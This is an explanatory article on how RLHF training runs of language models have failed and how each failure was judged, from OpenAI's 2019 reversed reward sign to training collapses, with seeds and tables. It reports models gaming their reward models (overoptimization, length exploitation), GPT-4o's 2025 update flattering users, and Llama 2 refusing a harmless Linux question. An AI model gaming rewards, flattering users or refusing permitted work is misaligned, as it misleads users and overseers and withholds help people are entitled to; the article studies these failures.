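# Documented failures of RLHF training runs in language-model research, and how each was judged a failure

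## What an RLHF run is and how to read a report that one failed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model to write text that people rate highly. It is useful for goals that nobody can state as a formula, such as writing a good summary, which most people cannot define even though they can pick the better of two. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied RLHF to OpenAI's language model GPT-2, and the release of ChatGPT three years later made the method famous. RLHF is now one of several training stages. The RLHF Book, a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, describes current practice as many rounds of training that mix imitation of example answers, learning from preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

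### From comparisons to a policy

Training starts from a model that can already write. Developers usually train it first on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and the resulting model is the baseline for the later steps. Paid workers, called labelers, then read a prompt with two or more outputs and pick the best one. The developers train a second network, the reward model (Anthropic's papers call it a preference model), on those choices to score any output. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to write outputs that score well. A run is one such training of one policy, with one configuration and one random seed.

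The usual recipe for the reward model comes from the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it in this form:

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the output the labeler chose, $y_r$ the output the labeler rejected, and $r$ the reward model's score. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all comparisons, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the chosen output scores 2 points higher, the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training reduces the loss, so the reward model learns to score chosen outputs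 above rejected ones.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged. Each team therefore has to set its own zero, and a reward of 3 in one paper can't be compared with a reward of 3 in another. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0. Ziegler and colleagues, who asked labelers to choose among four outputs instead of two, scaled theirs to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting model's outputs.

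The policy does not train on this score alone. The full reward is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

where $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the policy writes output $y$ in response to $x$, $\rho(y|x)$ is the same probability for the model it started from, and $\beta$ is a number that the developers choose. Suppose the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write a certain output. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so with $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the deduction is 0.23. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Hence the name KL penalty.

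The penalty exists because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what labelers compared. Ziegler's team trained a reward model on at most 60,000 human choices, then trained the policy for 2 million episodes. If the policy moves far from the starting model during that training, the reward model's scores become extrapolations. The penalty also preserves variety. In the team's experiments on style, it helped define the task as well, since labelers judged the style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. When the team removed the penalty and trained on an automatic score for positive sentiment, the policy wrote ungrammatical strings of cheerful words.

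In principle, the policy that maximizes $R$ gives each output a probability proportional to $\rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. This is the starting model reweighted toward high-scoring outputs, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the reweighting stronger. A report that omits $\beta$, or the KL divergence that the policy reached, doesn't show how strongly the team optimized for the score.

Most of the older cases use the algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes a batch of outputs, and a separate value network predicts the reward to expect. PPO then raises the probability of outputs that earned more reward than predicted and lowers the probability of the rest. It also limits how far one update can move the policy, so that an unlucky batch does less damage.

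The absence of a KL penalty from a 2026 report is not a sign of a mistake, though it may look like one to a reader who knows only older recipes. The recipes for the recent Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2 to K3 have no such penalty. These teams need it less because they use rewards that a program can verify, which are much less prone to exploitation than a learned reward model. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course that a very large KL divergence usually means a bug or a broken model, but he also shows a run without the penalty in which the divergence climbed and then fluctuated, and he calls the shape of that curve healthy.

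### What "the run failed" can mean

Teams watch the reward during training, but a rising reward shows only that the policy scores better with the reward model. The policy may still not be what the team wanted, because training and testing rely on proxies: the labelers' choices for the researchers' idea of quality, the reward model for the labelers, and a set of test prompts for the users. Any of these proxies can fail while the others hold, and authors call the result a failure whichever one it is.

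Surveys often sort the failures by cause. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces overoptimization to errors in the reward, excessive length to bias in the reward model, and loss of variety to a weak penalty. *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by the part of the system at fault, with 16 fault types in five families. Both schemes suit an engineer who already knows the cause, but a reader of a report seldom does, and its authors may not have known either. Zhang's team built a system to identify the fault from training records. Even though the team had planted every fault itself, the system's macro-F1 score (100% is perfect) was 85.5% on obvious faults and 42.2% on subtle ones.

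It is easier to establish which test a model failed. The tests have a natural order, from the code to the users, because failing an early test makes the evidence from later ones unreliable. If the program optimized the wrong quantity, we can't infer what the labelers preferred from the length of the model's answers.

1. Was the code correct? The program may have optimized something other than what the team intended, as when a bug at OpenAI in 2019 reversed the sign of the reward.
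2. Did training hold together? Reward, output length, variety or accuracy may break down suddenly or for good, which researchers call collapse.
3. Did an independent judge agree with the reward? If the score rises while fresh human comparisons, or a second reward model that the policy never trained on, show the output getting worse, the policy is overoptimized.
4. What did the reward gain consist of? Quality may really have risen, or the policy may have found one feature, such as length, that the reward model overvalues.
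5. Did one response appear everywhere? A phrase or a piece of advice can be good in each answer and absurd in all of them, and an average score will not reveal it.
6. Did the researchers agree with the labelers? A reward model can reproduce the labelers' choices faithfully when the choices themselves rest on a shortcut. OpenAI's 2019 summarizers, which copied their source, are the standard example.
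7. Did the result hold up with users and known answers? Release to the public, or questions with established answers, can expose a fault that every comparison inside the project missed.

A model can fail several of these at once. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, reports single responses that exploited the reward in more than one way.

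Researchers disagree about how much to assume before checking, especially about overoptimization. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls it "not a random failure of a specific training run", and Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, considers it unavoidable whenever the reward is itself a learned model. Another survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), more cautiously says that a higher score can accompany a better, unchanged or worse result on the real goal, so researchers have to measure which occurred. This cautious view is more useful for judging a single report because, even if quality always drops once training goes far enough, only a measurement can establish whether the policy in that report was trained that far.

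### Who noticed, when, and compared with what

A failure on a training curve may be visible within minutes, while other failures surface after release, when users complain. Ziegler and colleagues collected labels during training and often discovered a drop in label quality only after the run was over, when some of the bad labels could already have affected the reward model. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, describes a recurring pattern in which the training reward keeps climbing and the run looks healthy, while evaluations outside training peak and then decline. The date a failure is discovered therefore depends heavily on how the team monitors the run, and may be later than the date the problem began.

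The comparison matters as much as the date. Labelers preferred summaries from Stiennon's smaller RLHF model to human-written ones 61% of the time. That figure means little without the 43% that a supervised model ten times the size achieved against the same human summaries. When the complaint is about bad behavior, the starting model is an equally important baseline, because the behavior may predate RLHF. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* tests this by comparing each policy with its supervised predecessor. Under several reward designs, responses that a stricter judge rejected were more common among the samples where reinforcement learning had raised the reward than among samples overall. This is decent evidence that training reinforced the fault, which a list of bad outputs from the final model would not have been.

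After a run, a team may discard the model, repair it, keep it for study or release it, and this choice often reveals more about the team's standard than the word "failed" does. In *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI called its results mixed and conceded that the labelers' preferences "did not always match our own", but still presented the summarizers that copied text because they seldom stated anything false. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within three days because it flattered users.

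### Accidents, defects and deliberate breakdowns

An accident is an outcome the team did not intend and would undo if it could, like the reversed sign. A defect is a fault in a model that is otherwise an improvement, like the summarizers' copying. Labelers preferred those summarizers to the supervised baseline by a wide margin, so calling the whole project a failed run would ignore most of what it found.

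People can also explain a model's defects carelessly. Meta's 2023 chat model, Llama 2, refused to tell a user how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. Many people blamed "too much RLHF". Lambert calls that attribution inaccurate. The developers chose the balance between caution and help in their guidelines for the training data, and RLHF moved the model toward that balance. Deployment settings also played a part, including the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

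In a deliberate breakdown, researchers cause the failure in order to study it. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties to find out when labelers would stop agreeing with the reward model. The experiment required some of those policies to be bad. Zhang and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with 768 runs that contained a planted fault and 11 normal ones. They kept a faulty run only after confirming that the fault had taken effect. The failure rate of about 99% in their collection is therefore not an estimate of how often ordinary runs fail.

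### What counts as one failure

Some reports count runs, while others count checkpoints (saved copies of the policy from one point in training), whole projects, or product updates. A claim about one does not automatically apply to the others.

A workable training method can look like a failure in a single run, because results vary by chance. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes training a small model, using automatic rewards, to state how confident it was in its answers. Under three reward schemes, the model's average confidence stuck near 0.1 for hundreds of steps while its accuracy kept rising. When the researchers reran the experiments from the same starting model, the problem did not return, and they attributed it mostly to randomness in the algorithm.

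*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), on agents that operate software, reports a sharper split. On the hardest task, about 40% of runs scored near 0.09 and about 60% near 0.80. The mean of such a group is about 0.5, which is not close to either score. With only ten runs, the statistical test for two separate groups gave only p = 0.07, but with five it could barely have detected a split. Neither experiment used human feedback, but the warning still applies to RLHF because RLHF teams have rarely had the compute to repeat runs. One of Stiennon's larger policies, for example, took about 320 GPU-days to train. Ziegler's team left error bars off its human evaluations because it had no estimate of the variation between runs, and it attributed one poor policy to "randomness in RL".

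Whether a run is judged a failure can depend on which checkpoint the team chooses. A policy that is overoptimized at the end of training was probably better halfway through, and a team that saved the earlier copy has lost only some computing time. Teams also choose between checkpoints that are good at different things, so a checkpoint can be passed over without having failed. Lambert recounts that for Olmo 3, an open model from 2025, the developers released a checkpoint with higher scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning instead of others that did best on chat benchmarks.

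A product update is an even larger unit. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to ChatGPT often combines many small changes to training, which the company tests separately and then merges into one model. In the GPT-4o update, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model flatter users. A failed update like this may not include any single run that failed.

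## Was the code correct? The reversed reward sign of 2019

In 2019, by contrast, a single code change ruined a run at OpenAI. Ziegler and colleagues describe it in one paragraph near the end of their paper.

The team was training GPT-2 to continue stories cheerfully. The policy took an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) from BookCorpus, a collection of novels, and generated the next 24. Labelers chose the most positive and happy of four continuations, under instructions to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text "as strongly negative" even if its mood was cheerful.

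A later refactor, meant to restructure the code without changing what it computed, introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The policy therefore received higher rewards for text that labelers would have rejected. The bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the policy kept writing natural English. It quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only afterward.

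The policy probably learned to write explicit text, rather than merely sad text, because of how the reward model was trained. A gloomy continuation can still win a comparison if the other three are gloomier. An explicit one loses to anything inoffensive if labelers follow their instructions, and the loss function keeps lowering the score of text that always loses. Explicit text would then have had the lowest scores of all, which the reversed sign turned into the highest rewards. The better the reward model had learned the labelers' rule, the more reliably the faulty program trained the policy to break it. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" reports nothing wrong with the labels or the reward model.

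Ziegler and colleagues never state a failure criterion, but it is easy to infer. The output was the opposite of what the instructions called for, and anyone could see that by reading a few samples, without a metric or a baseline. The researchers and the labelers would have agreed that the run had failed, whereas they disagreed about the copying summarizers in the same paper. Their phrase "maximally bad output" is imprecise, because the penalty ruled out text too unlike the starting model's.

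### Two sign errors that cancel

The intended reward was $R = r - \beta \log(\pi/\rho)$, the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. Suppose a programmer reverses the sign of the whole expression:

$$-R = -r + \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

The policy now earns reward for low-scoring text and for moving away from the starting model. It can earn a lot of the second reward by writing text that the starting model would almost never write, and nearly all such text is gibberish. This is why "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" says that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text.

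Now suppose that the penalty inside the expression has the wrong sign as well:

$$-\left(r + \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\rho}\right) = -r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

The two errors cancel for the penalty, which again holds the policy close to natural language. Only the score remains reversed.

This reconstruction is based on a very short account, and it assumes that "the reward" in that account means all of $R$. If it meant only $r$, reversing the penalty too would have given $-r + \beta \log(\pi/\rho)$, the formula that leads to gibberish, but the policy wrote fluently.

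An invented example with $\beta = 0.1$ shows the effect of each error on three texts. A log-ratio of 3 means the policy is about 20 times as likely as the starting model to write the text, and a log-ratio of 60 means it is about $10^{26}$ times as likely.

| Text | Score $r$ | Log-ratio | Intended $R$ | All of $R$ negated | Only the penalty reversed | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 2 | 1 | 1.9 | −1.9 | 2.1 | −2.1 |
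| Explicit | −3 | 3 | −3.3 | 3.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 60 | −7.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | −5.0 |

Training favors the text with the highest number in its column. That is happy text in the correct program and gibberish with either error alone. With both errors, explicit text scores highest, at 2.7, and gibberish scores lowest. The log-ratios change as the policy trains, so the table shows the values at only one point in training.

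In the team's sentiment experiments, a controller adjusted $\beta$ to hold the KL divergence near 10, raising it by 2% per update whenever the divergence exceeded this target by a fifth or more. A larger $\beta$ pulls the policy back if the penalty works, but if the penalty is reversed, it rewards the policy more for drifting. The divergence then rises further, and $\beta$ doubles every 35 updates. If the faulty run used this controller, the second sign error also prevented this feedback loop.

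Nobody has published samples from a run with a reversed penalty. The closest evidence is the cheerful gibberish that the policy wrote when Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty. The policy continued three unrelated excerpts with the same text, which includes the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The sentiment model that supplied the reward rated such output 99.97% positive. Adding a reward for varied output did not make the text coherent. Removing the penalty is a milder mistake than reversing it, so these samples support the paper's claim that a flipped reward usually produces incoherent text.

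The code that OpenAI released with the paper has the structure that the reconstruction needs. According to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which examines it in detail, the code calculates a penalty for each token and adds the reward model's score at the last one. A sign error can therefore reverse the score, the penalty or their sum. Hugging Face's description omits a minus sign and adds $\beta$ times the log-ratio to the score, which, taken literally, would reward drift. This error is almost certainly only in the prose, because Hugging Face's reimplementation closely matched the learning curves of OpenAI's code.

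Programs also differ in where they put the minus sign for the penalty. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for a current training tool, uses the same name for the penalty term but subtracts it from the score. Either convention works if the minus sign appears exactly once, but a programmer who moves code from one to the other can easily end up with none or two.

OpenAI's released code, *lm-human-preferences*, is a working version, so it doesn't show which line was faulty in 2019. According to its description, it also lacks the code for generating labels, and OpenAI tested it only on the smallest GPT-2. The program gives a fixed score of −1 to any continuation without a period in roughly its last third. If the bug reversed that score too, run-on text earned +1, and explicit text must have scored below −1 before the reversal to beat it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*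 mentions no run-on sentences, so either explicit text did score that low or the bug didn't affect the fixed score.

### What the authors left out and what others added

Ziegler and colleagues give no samples or numbers from the faulty run. They don't say how long it lasted, what scores or KL divergence it reached, or which version of GPT-2 it trained. They also don't say whether labelers were rating the policy's output at the time, or whether any complained. OpenAI's blog post about the paper repeats its paragraph on the run almost word for word, so it adds no independent confirmation.

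Popular versions are more detailed. In January 2024, a user called Writer posted a video script about the incident to the Effective Altruism Forum. The script, written mainly by someone called Jai, describes a researcher making a slight edit before going home and labelers then struggling for hours to correct a policy that only gets worse. None of this is in the paper, which mentions a refactor and sleeping authors. In the script, the researchers also wake up and soon shut the model down, but according to the paper, training had already finished by then.

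The script says that OpenAI "has never revealed the exact details" and presents a deleted minus sign only as a plausible cause. Its explanation of the two reversals matches the algebra above. It also describes a feedback loop in which labelers reject explicit text, the reward model learns to score it lower, and the faulty program rewards it more. This would happen if the team was retraining the reward model on new labels during the run, as it did in some experiments, but it is unknown whether it did so in this one.

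### Could anyone have caught it during training?

A reward curve might have looked healthy, depending on which quantity the team plotted. PPO maximizes the total reward, so the total would have risen. In the invented example, it reaches 2.7 for explicit text. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the total should keep going up if training works as intended, and this run would have met that criterion. The KL divergence would also have looked normal, since the penalty was working.

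The reward model's raw score is more informative. It averages 0 at the start of training, then rises in a correct run. In the example, it would have fallen toward −3 in the faulty run. This check works only if the program records the score before the sign error affects it. Current tools plot score, divergence and total reward separately. They also print sample completions at intervals, and reading a few of these would have been enough to reveal the error in 2019.

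In runs with fresh labeling, the team also had a measure that did not depend on the signs in the code. Labelers regularly saw two continuations from the current policy beside two from the starting model, and the team recorded how often the policy won. An untrained policy should win about half the time and would lose 20 comparisons in a row only about once in a million, while a policy that writes only forbidden text should lose almost every time. An automatic alarm on this win rate could have stopped the run while the team slept.

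"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" suggests instead letting labelers stop training, much as any worker in a Toyota factory can stop the production line by pulling an Andon cord. The existing system gave labelers no way to object, since it accepted only the number of the best continuation, even if all four were obscene. According to OpenAI, labels typically came back about 30 minutes after the policy wrote the text, so a labeler with a cord could have stopped the run soon after the first bad batches. The program could already pause itself, because it waited whenever labels fell behind schedule.

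A cord that lets labelers stop training helps only if they see what the policy is currently writing. In the team's offline experiments, labelers compared outputs from the starting model before the policy trained, so they could not have seen the fault develop. The team planned to collect future labels in batches and train against a fixed reward model between batches. This makes software bugs easier to find, but labelers take longer to see a bad policy's outputs.

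The cord also needs a clear rule for when to pull it and stop a run. On the sentiment task, two labelers picked the same continuation only 38% of the time, against 25% for random choice, so letting anyone pull the cord over a disappointing sample would stop many good runs. A rule limited to content that the instructions explicitly forbade would have caught this case with few false alarms. Stopping the run would have saved computing time and spared the labelers some unpleasant reading, but someone would still have had to find the bug.

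### Does a bug count against RLHF?

One view is that the incident was a software engineering error. Any optimizer will pursue the wrong goal if a programmer reverses its objective, and correcting the sign removes the fault. The incident isn't evidence that labelers judge badly or that reward models misrepresent their judgments. It also can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" doesn't report how many runs finished without such an error.

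The opposing view is that RLHF makes this kind of error more dangerous than elsewhere. If a programmer reverses the objective in ordinary supervised training, the model soon produces useless nonsense. RLHF requires a reward model that can distinguish the best text from the worst and a penalty that keeps the policy fluent, so changing one sign in a correct program is enough to make it produce fluent bad text.

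The method also gives programmers many chances to make mistakes. In the team's online experiments, sampling, labeling, reward-model training and policy training all ran together. A bug in any of them would break the whole process, and the team could often find it only by switching part of the system offline. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) list more than 20 implementation details needed to reproduce OpenAI's later work on summaries. They say outside researchers had struggled to reproduce OpenAI's results partly because such details affect training stability.

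The second view is stronger on the question of how reliable RLHF is in practice, because nobody can run the method without software, but it has no bearing on whether human preferences are a good target. Writer's script blurs this distinction by calling the incident "outer misalignment", which means that the developers failed to specify what they wanted. The labelers' instructions specified it well enough, but the program did the opposite. The remedy was therefore to correct the code, rather than to write new instructions and perhaps collect new labels, as a bad specification would have required.

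Most bugs are harder to recognize than a policy that writes only obscenity, and some look like the failures that later checks are meant to find. Huang and colleagues warn against the common shortcut of using the same token to mark the end of a text and to fill unused space. Training then ignores the token in both roles, and the model often fails to learn when to stop. A reader who saw only the long outputs might blame the labelers' taste for length. Another error is to leave on dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. The same text then gets a different probability each time, which makes the KL penalty unreliable.

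The best protection is to test the program on a case with a known answer. Ziegler and colleagues did this with their automatic sentiment score, where they could estimate the highest reward achievable at a given KL divergence and compare the policy's reward with it. A reversed sign would have been obvious in that comparison. Checking only the first step of training is a weaker test, because the policy and the starting model are still identical then, so the KL penalty is zero whichever sign it has.

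In a stricter test, Hugging Face fed recorded prompts, responses and rewards from OpenAI's program into its own version and compared the first updates. The updates differed because two software libraries implement Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, slightly differently. With the same nominal settings, the newer library made much larger changes early in training, and the policy's estimated divergence after those updates was about six times as large. On the larger GPT-2 XL, one run reached a KL divergence of 17.5 against a target of 6. This spike came from the library's implementation of Adam, so changing the reward model would not have fixed it, though Hugging Face read it as a sign of overoptimization.

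## Did training hold together? Unstable, collapsed and omitted runs

A training run can optimize the right quantity and still break down. Researchers can detect this without reading the outputs, from curves of the reward, the KL divergence, the length and variety of the outputs, and the accuracy on any questions with known answers. It is harder to decide how bad a curve must look, and for how long, before the run counts as a failure.

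### What the logs show

The simplest sign of trouble is a reward that never rises. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen describes adapting OpenAI's released GPT-2 code to write music. The code gave a fixed score of −1 to any text without a period. Branwen's tunes were in ABC notation, a text format for music that seldom uses periods, so every sample scored −1 and training had no basis for favoring one sample over another. Branwen found the rule only after rereading OpenAI's paper to work out why the scores were so wrong.

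Training ran without the rule, but the tuned samples won only 93 of 210 blind comparisons. The run was stable and its result was disappointing, so it fails a different check. Branwen also had crashes that left old processes occupying the graphics cards' memory, which made the next run crash whatever its settings. At least twice, Branwen looked for the fault in a harmless change.

Newer algorithms can lose their signal one prompt at a time. Most of the recent cases use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares them with each other, so it needs no value network. An output with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

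$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the group. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If every output in a group earns the same reward, the prompt teaches the policy nothing. The average reward can look normal while this is true of most prompts, so some teams also log the share of such groups.

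A jump in KL divergence means a few updates have moved the policy unusually far. Output length can grow uncontrollably or shrink until the model has no room to reason.

Researchers track variety through entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Some decline is normal, because training concentrates probability on outputs that score well. If entropy falls too far, the outputs in a group become nearly identical, leaving little to compare. Entropy can also explode, and the policy then picks tokens almost at random. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training with checkable rewards on a few graphics cards, Verma (2026) recalls a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. When entropy collapses and then explodes, Verma first checks entropy, the spread of rewards and output length together.

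Whether a sudden fall in accuracy counts as a collapse depends on what the reward measured. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* includes two rewards that depend only on how well calibrated the model's confidence is. A small model trained to answer correctly got 95% of the easier questions in one mathematics collection right, while the same model trained on either of these rewards got fewer than 0.1% right. Training had not broken down, because a model that always answers wrongly and reports almost no confidence is well calibrated and so gets a high reward.

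Detecting a fault from logs is easier than identifying it. On the planted faults described earlier, Zhang and colleagues' system detected subtle faults with an F1 score of 73.9% but was much worse at naming them.

### What the early papers disclosed

Older papers mention broken runs in a sentence or a caption. Ziegler and colleagues blamed one poor policy on chance. They also found that policies with the same KL penalty but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, and they built an automatic controller for $\beta$ to make the policies comparable. They left error bars off their human evaluations and plotted the range over five seeds only for a small model with an automatic reward, where repeating a run required no human labels.

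In Anthropic's first large RLHF study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the team trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, using rewards learned from people's comparisons. According to a caption under the training curves, the team cut some runs off early "as they became unstable", and smaller models were generally harder to stabilize. The team thought this was likely because nearly all the comparisons involved text from 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model scored unfamiliar text from much smaller models less reliably.

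The caption gives no count and no definition of "unstable". The experiment called for two sets of seven policies, so the figure probably shows about 14 runs, and "some" could mean two of them or ten. Each curve plots reward against the square root of the KL divergence, and a run that was stopped early has no points beyond where it stopped. The right end of the plot therefore overrepresents runs that stayed stable.

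Bai and colleagues had trouble stabilizing RLHF on a 3-billion-parameter model trained to write code, so they left that size out of their coding results. Those results show RLHF hurting small models and helping large ones, and 3 billion parameters is in the middle of the range, where the effect may switch from harmful to helpful. The trend could well hold with that point included, but readers can't tell from the figure. The omission also leaves out a training failure that would matter to anyone choosing a model of that size.

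### Collapse under a learned reward

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, gives the fullest recent account of collapse in RLHF proper. The team trained reasoning models in stages, starting with RLHF. They trained the reward model on 82,000 pairs of answers. More than half came from two public collections of preferences annotated by people. The team generated others by giving a strong model a slightly off-topic version of the prompt and treating its answer as the worse one.

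In early experiments with a reward model of 7 billion parameters, training kept collapsing. The team tried three remedies.

- The team added a KL penalty, which its final recipe does without.
- Sequence-level loss averages over the tokens within each output first and then over outputs. The alternative, token-level loss, averages over all tokens at once, so an output of 1,000 tokens has ten times the influence of one of 100. Giving them equal influence restrained the growth in length that came with early collapse.
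- Reward shaping normalizes the rewards within a group and passes them through the tanh function, which keeps them between −1 and 1. A reward one standard deviation above the mean becomes 0.76 and one three deviations above becomes 0.995, so a freak score counts for little more than a good one.

The team then reported each version's best checkpoint from before the collapse. ArenaHard is a chat benchmark whose style-controlled version separates an answer's substance from its style. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition.

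| Settings (7B reward model, KL penalty throughout) | Step of best checkpoint | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style-controlled | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level loss | 350 | 46.63 | 43.05 | 52.55 |
| Sequence-level loss | 550 | 48.71 | 46.60 | 53.23 |
| Sequence-level loss and reward shaping | 950 | 50.78 | 45.76 | 51.20 |

These steps show when each run was at its best. Wang and colleagues read them as the length of stable training, which grew from 350 to 950, but the collapse came at some later step that they don't give. The longest-lasting run was not the best on every measure, since reward shaping raised the ordinary ArenaHard score by two points but lowered the style-controlled and mathematics scores. All three versions had the KL penalty, so the table contains no evidence about that remedy, and the only support for it is the team's own statement.

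A larger reward model helped more. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model and a different policy, training was stable without any of the remedies. The best checkpoint without them came at step 600 and scored 91.04 on ArenaHard, while the best with all of them came at step 500 and scored 90.03. The team concluded that the remedies are worth using only when a run shows signs of instability. The paper's text describes the training as stable, but its table labels these checkpoints too as the best "before collapse", so it is unclear whether either run eventually collapsed.

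Training often became unstable or collapsed when the NVIDIA team used prompts unlike those the reward model had learned from. The suspected cause is that the reward model's scores were misleading on such prompts, as Bai and colleagues had suggested three years earlier. The NVIDIA team therefore took its RLHF prompts from the reward model's training data. Two groups using different algorithms reached the same diagnosis, which is fairly good evidence for it, although neither reports how many runs failed.

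### A numerical threshold

In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) did define collapse. They trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, to solve mathematics problems in fewer tokens. A program checked the answers and adjusted the reward for length, without using human preferences. They counted a run as collapsed if its average reasoning length fell below a cutoff, such as 500 tokens on the MATH-500 test, and its accuracy was at least 5% below its peak for 200 or more consecutive steps. A brief dip or a harmless shortening therefore didn't count. They call this "reward collapse", but Zhang and colleagues use that term for rewards stuck near zero.

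Two of the runs differed only in their random seed. In both, the reward included a bonus for short correct answers and did not depend on the length of wrong ones.

| Step | First seed: accuracy | First seed: tokens | Second seed: accuracy | Second seed: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2% | 5,142 | 87.8% | 4,753 |
| 400 | 88.6% | 4,678 | 87.8% | 2,778 |
| 600 | 88.0% | 3,937 | 80.6% | 1,634 |
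| 800 | 87.0% | 2,977 | 67.8% | 970 |
| 1,000 | 87.8% | 2,571 | 55.8% | 984 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% | 2,255 | 59.6% | 591 |

At step 400 the two runs' accuracies were within a point of each other, but the second run's answers were already about 40% shorter, so answer length was an earlier warning sign than accuracy.

The team dates the second run's collapse to step 600, when its outputs averaged 1,634 tokens, including both the reasoning and the final answer. Readers therefore can't tell whether the reasoning had fallen below 500 tokens. Unless the final answers averaged more than 1,100 tokens, the team must have dated the collapse by accuracy alone.

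Its classification of the first run as stable is also fragile. Training stopped with the run 4.2 points below its peak, just inside the limit. On OlympiadBench, a harder test, the model scored 33.2% after this run, down from 55.3% before training and close to the 32.5% from a run the team classed as collapsed. The classification therefore holds only for the easier test.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* is one of the few papers to report both the number of failed runs and the total number of runs. Training collapsed in all 8 runs whose reward varied continuously with the length of wrong answers and in 1 of the 6 others, for a total of 9 of 14 (64%). The paper lists only 11 configurations and doesn't explain how they correspond to the 14 runs, and its compute figures leave out pilot runs. The team chose several of these rewards to find out what causes collapse, so the 64% can't be used to estimate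 how often ordinary training collapses.

The contrast between 8 of 8 and 1 of 6 is weaker than it looks. The published method GRPO-LEAD collapsed and must be among the eight, but according to the paper's appendix, it gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length.

The team's explanation for the contrast also has problems. When all the answers in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and GRPO divides these small differences by a small standard deviation. A trivial difference in length can then move the policy as strongly as the difference between right and wrong, but the advantages can't grow without limit, as the team argues. In a group of two they are always 1 and −1, and in a group of 16 none can exceed $\sqrt{15}$, about 3.9.

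Even that version assumes that the reward falls as wrong answers get longer. In the three runs that tested the size of the penalty, the printed formula gives a wrong answer of length $\ell$ the reward $-\beta(1-\ell/L)$, where $L$ is the maximum length and $\beta$ here is the size of the penalty. This reward rises with length, so it would encourage long answers. Either the formula has a sign error or the explanation doesn't fit those runs.

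### One recipe, two seeds

A collapsed run can also recover. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to stop giving harmful answers. In one condition, the reward came from GPT-4o-mini, which gave each answer to a harmful request a 1 if it judged the answer harmless and a 0 otherwise. The team ran this condition with two seeds and tested both on HarmBench, which measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, so lower scores are better.

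| | Before training | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 42 | 28.7% | 4.0% | 27.3% | 6.0% |
| Seed 43 | 28.7% | 73.0% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

At step 100, seed 42 seemed to be doing very well and seed 43 very badly. By step 200 their positions had reversed, and by step 300 they were nearly level. A team that stopped unstable runs early would have recorded seed 43 as a failure and never seen it recover. This shows that stopping a run can decide how it is classified, but not that the runs Anthropic stopped in 2022 would have recovered.

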